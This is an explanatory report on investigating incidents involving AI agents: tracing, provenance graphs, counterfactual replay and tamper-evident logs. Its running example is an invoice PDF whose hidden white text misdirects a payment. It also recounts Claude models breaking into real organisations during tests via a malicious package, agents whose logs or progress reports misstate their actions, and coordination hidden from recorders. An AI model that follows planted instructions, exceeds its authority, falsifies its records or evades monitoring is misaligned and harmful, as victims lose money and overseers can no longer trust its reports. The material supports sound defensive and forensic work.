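When Google's tracing system, Dapper, traced every request to a group of web search servers, the average response time rose by 16.3%. When it traced one request in 1,024, the change was too small to measure. This small sample was enough for Google because anything notable in a busy service happens thousands of times. A fraudulent payment may happen only once, and at that sampling rate the chance that it was traced is less than 0.1%.

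Sigelman and colleagues write that services handling only dozens of requests a second can trace every request with acceptable overhead, and a payment run makes far fewer. Creating a span took about 0.2 microseconds on Google's servers, a negligible delay for an agent that waits seconds for each model response. The fuller decision record in CUSTOS reduced a test gateway's throughput by 1.9–3.0%, which also seems acceptable for an agent that handles money.

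Some companies wait until a task ends and keep its trace only if something failed or took too long. That rule would discard the trace of the wrong payment, which succeeded without errors. A better rule would keep every trace that includes a payment or a change of bank details.

Spans themselves take up little space. Dapper's averaged 426 bytes, though Google still collected more than a terabyte a day. The text in an agent's context takes up much more, because the software sends the whole context to the model at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* bytes and the company stores every model call in full, it needs

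*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

bytes. With 100 steps of 4 kilobytes each, that is about 20 megabytes. Storing each piece of text once and listing its identifier in later spans would take about 400 kilobytes, plus the lists.

Dapper's users wanted at least two weeks of data. That is too short for payments, since a supplier may not complain for a month or more. The company needs to keep its token table for at least as long as its traces.

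### Private data in prompts

Prompts can contain salaries, medical details or passwords, and a trace that includes them copies them to another system, where different people may be able to read them. Dapper recorded the names of the functions that programs called, but not the data they exchanged unless a developer chose to add some. OpenTelemetry also omits message content by default, and W3C forbids personal information in the trace headers. Wang recommends deciding what to filter, how long to keep the content and who may read it before turning on content recording.

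Without the content, though, the investigator can see that the reading agent opened an invoice and the paying agent then changed the ledger, but not what the report said. One compromise is to store the text separately, with stricter access, and put only a reference in the span. Google's engineers did something similar when they used trace identifiers to match Dapper's records with search queries from a protected log.

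In the payment run, the invoice store already has the PDF, so the span needs only the file's version and hash. The reading agent's report exists nowhere else, so the company would have to save it. A hash doesn't hide short values, because someone could recover an eight-digit account number from its hash by trying all 100 million possibilities in very little time.

Logs can also contain text written by an attacker. Manivannan and Alharthi note that Amazon's log copies file names and the sender's description of its software unchanged. If the company later has an AI model read the logs, the model could encounter another hidden instruction in a file name. They recommend limiting the length of these fields, marking them as data and separating them from the fields the cloud provider fills in, though their prototype doesn't yet do this.

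## How investigators trace an incident back to its cause

In the payment run's trace, the invoice with the white text and the change to the ledger are on different branches. An investigator can connect them by rearranging the same records into a provenance graph, in which each event or piece of data points to its sources. The records that supply these pointers are the spans' parents, the lists of text that entered each model call, and the reference that the ledger stored with the new bank details.

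| Item | What it came from |
|---|---|
| The transfer of £3,200 | The payment request |
| The payment request | The clerk's request, the list of approved invoices and supplier 12's bank details |
| Supplier 12's bank details (account ending 9036) | The ledger edit at 14:31:54 |
| The ledger edit | The paying agent's model call at 14:31:50 |
| That model call | The clerk's request, the report on invoice 2071 and the reports on earlier invoices |
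| The report on invoice 2071 | The text of the PDF, including the white text |

### Searching backward and forward

The investigator starts from the transfer, looks up what it came from, and repeats this for each new item until there are no more. The search leads back through the ledger edit and the reading agent's report to the PDF. It also leads to the clerk's request and the list of approved invoices, because the transfer depended on those too. The search therefore produces a list of possible causes, and the investigator still has to choose among them.

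A forward search from the white text finds what else it affected. Suppose another instance of the paying agent paid supplier 12 a further £1,850 on 11 December. That payment belongs to a different task and trace, but the search finds it because it used the same ledger record. A payment to supplier 12 on 27 November was unaffected because it came before the edit. The company now knows that it has lost £5,050 and that it must correct the ledger before anyone pays this supplier again.

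Investigators have traced ordinary break-ins to their cause this way since 2003, when King and Chen presented BackTracker. It starts from a suspicious file or process and works backward through the operating system's records of which programs started others and which files they used. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how later research added forward searches and live monitoring, and how hard these methods are to run at scale. A large organisation can generate hundreds of millions of records a day.

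BackTracker's method carries over to agents, but the operating system log it relies on doesn't capture every cause. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) point out that agents influence one another through ordinary language, which leaves no link in that log. The operating system could record that the reading agent opened the PDF, but not that one sentence in the reading agent's report led the paying agent to edit the ledger.

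Many companies will have only a list of tool calls in time order. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a graph from such a list. The software adds a definite link when a later call contains an identifier that an earlier call returned, such as a file name or web address. It keeps weaker matches, such as a shared value or search term, as candidate links. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the software rejects any that break the time order or refer to items that don't exist. An investigator can tell the definite links, the candidates and the model's changes apart, and so can see which parts of the graph are guesses. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten traces by hand but have not published an accuracy figure.

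### Too many possible causes

A program that runs all day may read thousands of files and write hundreds. If the log doesn't show which inputs the program used for each output, every file it writes seems to depend on everything it read earlier. Security researchers call this dependency explosion. A 2013 remedy for ordinary programs divides a long run into smaller units of work and links inputs to outputs only within each unit.

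Agents make the problem worse, because anything in a model's context may influence every later choice. Suppose the paying agent handles all 12 invoices in one context and pays each one after reading its report. The first payment could depend on one report, the second on two and the last on 12, which gives

1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78

possible links between reports and payments. Only 12 of these connect a payment to its own invoice. The clerk's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions add more links to every payment. A forward search from the white text would also mark every payment the agent made later that afternoon as suspect, including those that went to the right accounts.

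Sardianos and colleagues reduce the number of links in two steps. They first split the context into units by source, similar to the lists of text in the spans. Software outside the agent labels the units, so neither the agent nor the text can change a label. The investigator can then ask which of nine reports influenced the ledger edit, instead of treating the whole context as one cause.

The investigator then prunes links that look weak. One test that takes little compute compares the words and meaning of each unit with those of the later action. In the payment run, the new account number appears in the ledger edit and in the report on invoice 2071 but in none of the other reports, so the investigator would start with that report. If the model's internals are accessible, another test estimates how much each unit contributed to the output.

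Both tests can be wrong. For example, an instruction to "use the details in the attached letter" would share no account number with the ledger edit it caused. Sardianos and colleagues therefore use these tests only to decide which links to examine more closely, and they require an experiment to support a claim about cause.

### Rerunning the task without the suspect

Counterfactual replay repeats a task with one thing changed and compares how often the harm occurs. For an event *X*, the effect is

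*v*(*X*) = P(harm) − P(harm without *X*)

In the payment run, the company would restore the ledger and the agents' context to their state just before the reading agent opened invoice 2071. Its software would answer the agents' tool calls from the recorded results, or from a copy of the ledger, so that no real money moved. Suppose the money goes to the wrong account in 96 of 100 unchanged runs, but in only 2 of another 100 runs with the white text removed. The effect is 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.89 to 0.99, which is strong evidence that the white text caused the loss.

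To measure the full effect of an event, an investigator has to start before it. If the company removed the white text but left the edited ledger in place, the agent would still pay the wrong account, and the white text would seem harmless. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against pairing a corrected history with a world that the error has already damaged.

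They also list alternatives to deletion. One is to substitute harmless text of the same length, which guards against the chance that any change to the context would have altered the result. Another is to keep the words and change their apparent source. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected the same false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. The company could test whether the paying agent trusted the new bank details because they came from a fellow agent by presenting the same sentence as a quotation from the supplier's PDF and seeing whether the agent still edited the ledger.

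A large effect doesn't establish fault. Without the clerk's request, there would be no payment and no loss, so the request would also have an effect of about 0.96. Sardianos and colleagues therefore report cause, responsibility and accountability separately.

### Finding the point of no return

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for identifying which step caused an incident. The software keeps everything before a step unchanged, has the model make that step's choice again, and lets the task continue. If the harm becomes much less frequent, the original choice contributed to it.

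Redrawing one choice also redraws all the later ones, so an unimportant early step can appear to matter because the model may choose differently at the decisive step in the rerun. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose redrawing still makes a clear difference. In the payment run, redrawing the paying agent's model call at 14:31:50 might lead the agent to question the new account number. Once the ledger has changed, redrawing the choice to pay would seldom help, because the agent would look up the wrong account. The call at 14:31:50 would then be the point of no return, even though the payment tool moved the money.

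Shah tested the method on a small artificial model with three steps, and it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. A second artificial model failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. For such cases Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages how much each step adds to the harm over all the orders in which the steps could be added. The two steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant third scored about 0. The scores summed to 0.909, and the exact answer was 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but Shah reports no accuracy on real failures, and the demonstrations used imitation tools.

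### When more than one agent was involved

Removing agents one at a time can make it look as if none of them caused the incident. Suppose the company has two reading agents open every invoice, and the paying agent accepts new bank details from either. Both pass on the white text. If the company reruns the task without one reading agent, the other still supplies the wrong account, so removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome.

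Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate version of this attribution laundering, in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that no single one seems to matter. They detect it by comparing the effect of removing the whole group *A* with the sum of the effects of removing each member *a*:

ρ = (*v*(*A*) − Σ *v*(*a*)) / *v*(*A*)

They call ρ the synergy residual. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the harm always happens unless the company removes something necessary to it.

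| | Two redundant reading agents | One reading agent, then the paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing only the first | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing only the second | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy residual ρ | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 | (1 − 2) / 1 = −1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

A residual of 1 means that correcting either reading agent alone would not have prevented the loss. The company has to correct both, or change how the paying agent treats their reports. A residual of −1 means that a good check at either agent would have been enough. The Shapley value can't distinguish these cases because it splits the responsibility equally in both.

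The residual, ρ, depends on which agents the investigator includes. With the two redundant reading agents and the paying agent in one group, the individual effects are 0, 0 and 1, so ρ is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. This hides the redundancy between the reading agents. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied the residual on such mixed arrangements. They also note that companies often duplicate agents for reliability, so a high residual is not evidence of bad intent.

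A backup agent causes a related problem. Suppose the second reading agent opens an invoice only if the first fails to report. It did nothing in the real incident, but in a rerun without the first agent it would step in and the loss would still happen. The investigator can instead keep the backup inactive, as it was in the incident, and then remove the first agent. The loss no longer happens, which identifies the first agent as a cause. HANSARD reports how many agents the investigator had to hold to their actual behavior in this way. It exists only as a design, and Sardianos and colleagues have not tested these measures on real incidents.

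### Why a replay gives only a probability

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same context can lead to different actions. Shah explains that even with the randomness turned down, a hosted model's answers can still vary, because the provider processes many customers' requests together and the size of the batch changes how the computer rounds its sums. Some models don't let customers adjust the randomness at all, and a provider may change a model without notice.

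A company that runs its own model can reproduce outputs more reliably. Shah found that a local model with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, repeats its output exactly. Du and Chen's method also handles one request at a time, because simultaneous requests can change the result even with fixed seeds.

An investigator testing a hosted model needs enough runs to separate an effect from chance. The effect of 0.94 was obvious after 100 runs of each kind. If the harm had occurred in 55 of the unchanged runs and 45 of the edited ones, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.24, so the event might have had no effect. With 400 runs of each kind at the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.17. If the provider has retired the model, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim.

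To reproduce an incident, investigators also need the rest of the system to behave as it did at the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same saved state all matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

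An investigator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was accurate. Checking only the final results would also have missed the fault, because they matched in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited replay with the original run and publishing how often the two agree. They found no such figure reported for any of the replay methods they examined.

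### How often the methods find the right agent

Much of the research on finding the agent and step at fault builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. In the benchmark, the step at fault is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Du and Chen report that the best methods in the original study, which had a language model read and judge the log, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

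Its successor, Who&When Pro, is much larger, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). The designers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known from an experiment instead of someone's opinion. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested a newer method on 1,228 failed runs from both benchmarks. The software estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used the information from those steps properly. In one example, a program correctly named Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, and the next agent misread the answer as Honolulu and Quincy. A graph that shows only where the information came from would link the wrong answer to a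 correct source.

BLADE found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model reading the whole log. It matched or beat the seven other methods on each of five sets of runs. Adding the links alone gave mixed results, but adding the checks on how agents used information improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this. In the payment run, such a check might distinguish the reading agent, which passed on what the PDF contained, from the paying agent, which accepted new bank details without verifying them.

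BLADE still relies on reading a log, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that no such reading can separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In one agent-safety benchmark they cite, 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks arrived through replies from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled test cases used that route, so the high share doesn't show that the route helped attacks succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) goes beyond reading the log by replacing a suspect step with a corrected version and rerunning everything after it. It counts the step as responsible if any of several corrections makes the task succeed.

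The quality of the records may matter more than the method used to trace an incident. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents 975 pairs of business tasks for groups of three to 11 agents. The tasks in each pair are identical except that, in one, a legitimate participant misuses something it controls. For example, a service might describe itself misleadingly so that a coordinating agent chooses it to supply a payment's approval status. The researchers ran the tasks with three language models and three protocols for agent communication.

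For each run that ended in harm, the researchers gave the same model two versions of the evidence and asked which agent was responsible. One version contained only the protocol's logs. The other also linked the choice of a participant to the message it delivered, the agent that used the message and the effect on the task. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which falls when the model misses a responsible agent or names one that was not responsible.

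| Protocol | F1 with its own logs | F1 with linked records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service (BCS) | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average over protocols and types of attack | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP's logs recorded identities, logins and calls, but not which agent used a result or what happened next. BCS did better because a central coordinator tracked sessions and messages. It still scored only 11.1% for attacks on identity, because its logs didn't show why the system had chosen a participant or whether that participant had authority for the role.

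This is the best direct evidence that causal links help investigators, since the incidents, the model and the instructions were the same in both conditions. A company should probably expect lower scores, because the same team designed the attacks and the linked records, only one participant misbehaved in each task, and nobody tampered with the evidence. Choosing the guilty agent from a short list is also easier than finding the exact step that went wrong.

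### How Anthropic reconstructed its models' break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

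In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the four incidents within a day or so. The review missed some other runs with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

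In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's live database. The path back to the cause resembles a backward search:

1. The model entered the database with credentials that belonged to the company.
2. It had obtained them from the company's scanner, which leaked them while installing a malicious software package.
3. The package came from PyPI, a public store of Python software, where the model had uploaded it.
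4. The model chose this plan after reading a document in the test environment, which indicated that a user of the fictional company would install a package of that name.
5. The upload was possible because the test machines could reach the internet.

Anthropic could tell from the transcript that the model reached the internet at action 30, settled on the plan between actions 60 and 69, and published the package at about action 1,400.

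Investigators had more difficulty establishing why the model went ahead. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic's July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), accepted this as the reason and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's statements.

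Rerunning Mythos 5 from edited transcripts helped change Anthropic's view of the cause. Anthropic inserted evidence that the internet was real just before the point where the model committed to the upload. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful course in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. So a mistaken belief that the target was simulated could not fully explain the behaviour. When Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet, the model never made the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

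The reruns also weakened a reassuring conclusion from July, when Anthropic had noted with approval that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning. Evidence that the company was real did affect whether the model stopped, but its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

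These reruns had limits. In the longer ones, another Claude model invented the tools' replies, and language models classified most of the results. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken doubts about the simulation in the models' internal activity, but it considers this evidence weak. It still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience with that kind of evidence. The July mistake seems a good reason to check such statements against reruns. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning during later tests also accepted the simulation story and would have missed the incident.

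### What an outsider could not have known

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Even if they had, their own records would have covered only the last few steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that investigators need, and Anthropic held most of it.

| Information needed | What Anthropic had | What an affected organisation would probably have |
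|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, outside text, reasoning and actions | Complete transcripts, including the false statement about internet access | Its own logs of the intruder's requests |
| System documentation and access: versions, settings, changes and the model itself | The models, their internal activity and their training history | Public documents, if it knew which model was involved |
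| Tool information: what each tool could do, its state and its errors | Tool results in the transcripts, and the test setup through its partner | The malicious package, or the account that the intruder used |

An affected organisation could have established that someone used stolen credentials, and perhaps traced them to the package. It could not have learned that the intruder was taking part in a test, or rerun the model to find out what would have stopped it. An outside check is possible only because Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its staff and a wide range of transcripts for at least eight weeks.

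Ezell and colleagues illustrate the same gap with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices described the attack but left out the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the details of the repair. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or had classified it as hostile and followed it anyway. They also couldn't judge how well the repair worked.

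Since full logs may contain private data, Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include a redacted log, along with the exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, and the tools involved. The developer and the company running the agent should keep the complete logs, the change history and the details of each tool's state, and give them to investigators on request. For serious incidents, they should also let investigators use the model itself.

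These records have to last until somebody notices the harm. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days, and some customers had agreements under which it kept none. Thirty days may be too short for the payment run, and they suggest longer storage for agents that make financial decisions.

Even with all this, an investigator may have evidence from only one party. Under Sardianos and colleagues' rules, a recorded sequence of events supports a description of what happened, but a claim about cause also needs replay. Naming a responsible person or organisation needs matching records from independent parties as well. In the payment run, the payment firm's log could serve as the independent record if it contains an identifier that the company also recorded.

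## What makes the record trustworthy

An investigator can match the company's and the payment firm's logs using an identifier that both recorded, but the match proves little if someone has altered either log or left things out. Several parties could do this, and Du and Chen point out that when agents jointly cause harm, everyone involved has reason to blame everyone else.

| Party | What it could do to the record | What could expose it |
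|---|---|---|
| The paying agent, or a malicious plug-in in its software | Omit steps, invent them or describe them falsely | Records written by a gateway or the payment service |
| The company, or an intruder with administrator access | Rewrite any log on the company's systems | A fingerprint of the log that an outsider keeps |
| The logging service | Drop or reorder entries, or give different people different versions | Fingerprints that everyone can compare |
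| The payment firm | Rewrite its own log | The company's log, or the bank's |

### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The first entry uses an agreed starting value, *h*₀. The company's log of the payment run could contain the three entries below, whose hashes are invented and shortened.

| | Entry | Stored hash | Hash after an edit to entry 2 |
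|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reading agent opens invoice 2071 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The paying agent changes supplier 12's account to one ending 9036 | b250 | 0f93 |
| 3 | The paying agent pays £3,200 to that account | e4a8 | 61d7 |

If someone edits entry 2 to record only an account lookup, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 0f93 for that entry instead of the stored b250. If the editor also replaces the stored hash, the check fails at entry 3.

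An editor who controls the whole log can recompute that hash too, which makes the chain valid again. The log now ends in 61d7 instead of e4a8, but nobody will notice unless someone else kept a copy of the original hash. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges both weaknesses in the system's log. The system's checker can therefore compare the log with a copy of the latest hash and an entry count, both stored elsewhere.

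A secret key makes the record harder to rewrite. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain built with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use. The software detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. That result follows from the mathematics as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. The company has the key, so a keyed chain protects the company from intruders much better than it protects the supplier from the company.

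Signatures also show who wrote an entry. In Du and Chen's simulated incidents, forged messages in an unsigned log caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials. When every message needed its author's signature, the forgeries failed the check and had no effect. These tests assume that nobody has stolen a signing key.

The company can publish its log's fingerprint as it goes, so that it can't quietly replace the log later. A transparency log does this with a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. Someone who has the root can check that an entry is in a log of *n* entries using about log₂ *n* other hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. Public logs of this kind already record website certificates. *A Black Box for Agentic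 Processes* (2026) warns that if the company runs an append-only log entirely within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company.

### A valid log can still be incomplete

All these checks cover only the entries in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose agent sends emails with attachments. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

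Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone cannot settle such a case. The payment run could have gone two ways. In one, the agent made 12 proper payments. In the other, it made the same 12 and a thirteenth to an unapproved account, which its software never logged. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must reach the same conclusion about both. To support the claim that every payment went to an approved account, the company needs a record that neither the agent nor its operators write. Disproving the claim is easier, because one authenticated payment to an unapproved account is enough.

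A log entry can also lack the detail needed to make it useful. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes an action that a log covers from one that an investigator can reconstruct. If the log records that the agent called the payment tool but omits the account number, it covers the payment, but an investigator can't reconstruct it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for real agent software. They had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework. They then modified the coding agent aider to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider had hashed the false record.

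Gaps also appeared when nobody was cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a related reason, the records were incomplete in 19 of 28 runs of the released version, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting altered records. When Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records, one model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% of the altered records.

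### Recording where the agent can't avoid it

HANSARD, the proposed design for investigating groups of agents, places recorders outside the agents at five points. Sardianos and colleagues chose points that an agent must pass through to act.

| Recording point | Example from the payment run |
|---|---|
| Call to a model | The text that the paying agent's software sends, and the model's reply |
| Call to a tool | The request to change supplier 12's bank details |
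| Message between agents | The reading agent's report |
| Write to memory | A note that saves the new account for next week |
| Delegation | The paying agent's permission for the reading agent to open invoices |

Each recorder numbers its entries, links them in a hash chain and signs them with a key in protected hardware. It also repeatedly publishes the root of its log. If somebody removes entry 59 from the tool recorder's log, the software can raise an alarm as soon as entry 60 arrives, because the numbering jumps from 58 to 60. If the company instead renumbers the later entries, the log no longer matches the published root.

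Investigators can't tell from the numbers when a dishonest recorder leaves out an action and gives its number to the next one. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within one organisation. Investigators can catch it only when its log conflicts with another organisation's, so the design needs several organisations to take part.

HANSARD is still only a design, and nobody knows how much overhead five recorders would add to a busy system. The best evidence for its basic idea comes from Dai and colleagues, who built a recorder outside the agent's software. It logged all traffic with the model, every program started and every file changed. A script then checked the agent's own record against this log for omissions and inventions. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records as falsified. The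 model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly, which is evidence that the researchers hadn't altered the log.

In an earlier test, the script's rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added more exemptions for text that the software legitimately writes itself. All the runs were coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so a company would probably have to adjust the rules to its own agents.

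Recording both the model's traffic and the agent's actions proved important. In one experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The recorder had separately logged the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

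### What stays unrecorded

A recorder captures only what passes through it. Agents could influence each other through a shared file that no recorder covers, or hide a signal in the wording of an ordinary message. Neither leaves a gap in the numbering. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between simulated agents out of the recorded channel, an average of 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, on a scale where 1 means full responsibility. Their method missed that responsibility but did not shift it to anyone else in any of the 1,200 cases.

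Sardianos and colleagues propose that the company sign and publish a list of recorded and unrecorded channels before the agents start work. If the company lists the agents' shared folder as unrecorded, an investigator knows that the missing records never existed. If the company commits to recording every tool call and some are missing, it has to explain why.

### Why an agent's explanation isn't evidence of the cause

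*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt the paying agent's own explanation of the wrong payment. A language model can't observe the internal process that produced its output. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, and models tend to produce coherent reasons that please the person asking.

A model's frank confession isn't much more trustworthy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing and explained their choices after learning the truth. One model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other. Stereotypes also affected its judgements more than any other model's.

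Agents' ordinary progress reports leave out most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports from thousands of real coding sessions with the tool logs, and found that a report mentioned about one action in 11. Some omission is reasonable in a summary, but the reports also drifted towards the agent's original plan as the work departed from it. Readers who rely on the report are therefore most likely to be misled when something unplanned has happened.

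HANSARD records an agent's explanation in the provenance graph as the agent's output, but draws no causal link from it. The paying agent might correctly blame the invoice, and an investigator could test that with a replay. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins shows the risk of skipping that test.

### Comparing reported and intercepted tool calls

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that agents' explanations are still worth collecting. Their proposal from March 2026, the Agent Execution Record (AER), has the agent write down at each step what it intends, what it observed and what it concluded. It also records the tool calls. Three programs independently record what the agent does:

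- A wrapper around each local Model Context Protocol tool logs every request and reply.
- A trap in the command line logs each command before it runs.
- A watcher logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. After the task, another program compares them with the agent's record and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. It looks for unreported calls, invented calls, and calls whose reported tool or input values differ from the real ones. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. In the payment run, if the agent reported paying supplier 12's usual account, the comparison would catch the false report because the intercepted request would contain the account ending 9036.

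The comparison can't check the agent's stated reasons. It also protects the record from the agent but not from the company, which builds and runs all three programs.

AER's checks remain largely untested. Vispute and Kadam of Oracle have a reference implementation and an early deployment on an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. They describe how they plan to measure fidelity but report no scores. *Hearsay*'s results suggest that this kind of comparison can work, though they come from different software.

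### When each organisation has part of the trace

The payment firm knows that it received a valid request and moved the money, but not what the clerk asked for or what the invoice contained. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) points out that the company can supply its own log, but the payment firm would then be relying on the party whose claim it wants to check.

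Each party also has reasons to keep its records private. The company's prompts may contain customers' details, the model provider may want to protect trade secrets, and anyone at fault may prefer that the others never find out. The organisations could deal with this in several ways:

| Arrangement | What a party discloses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared log | Relevant entries as they happen | Partners may learn about unrelated business |
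| Signed shares | Its own signed part of the trace | It can sign a false or incomplete record |
| Published roots | A root at the time, and entries under legal process | Investigators may wait a long time for the entries |
| Selective disclosure | Chosen entries, with proof that they are in the log | It can choose the entries that help its case |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* combines the first two. Participants share a tamper-evident log and a way to verify each agent's owner. Each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions, which commits it to that version but doesn't prove that the actions happened. If the company signs a record of a £3,200 payment, it can't later produce another version without contradicting itself. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has each organisation keep its own signed chain instead, and notes that the commitment fails if someone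 steals the signing key.

HANSARD uses published roots, so the payment firm could check that an entry was in the company's log on the day of the payment, even if it had no access to the log before the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of each event so that a party can reveal one without the others, but it isn't designed to guarantee that every event reaches the log. The company could reveal the clerk's innocent request and withhold the reading agent's report. Numbered entries would at least show the payment firm that an entry had been withheld.

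Public incident reports involve a similar choice, and they usually need less detail than the logs behind them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that an attacker who knows what the reports include could design an attack that doesn't show up in them.

An outside auditor could inspect the full records without giving them to the other parties. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an internal audit team uses a second agent built on the same family of models and reads logs that the operator can rewrite. It gives this audit the lowest grade for independence, because a rewritten log would mislead the team and both agents could make the same mistakes. An outside firm gets a higher grade by using another vendor's model, fixed matching rules and logs with published proofs.

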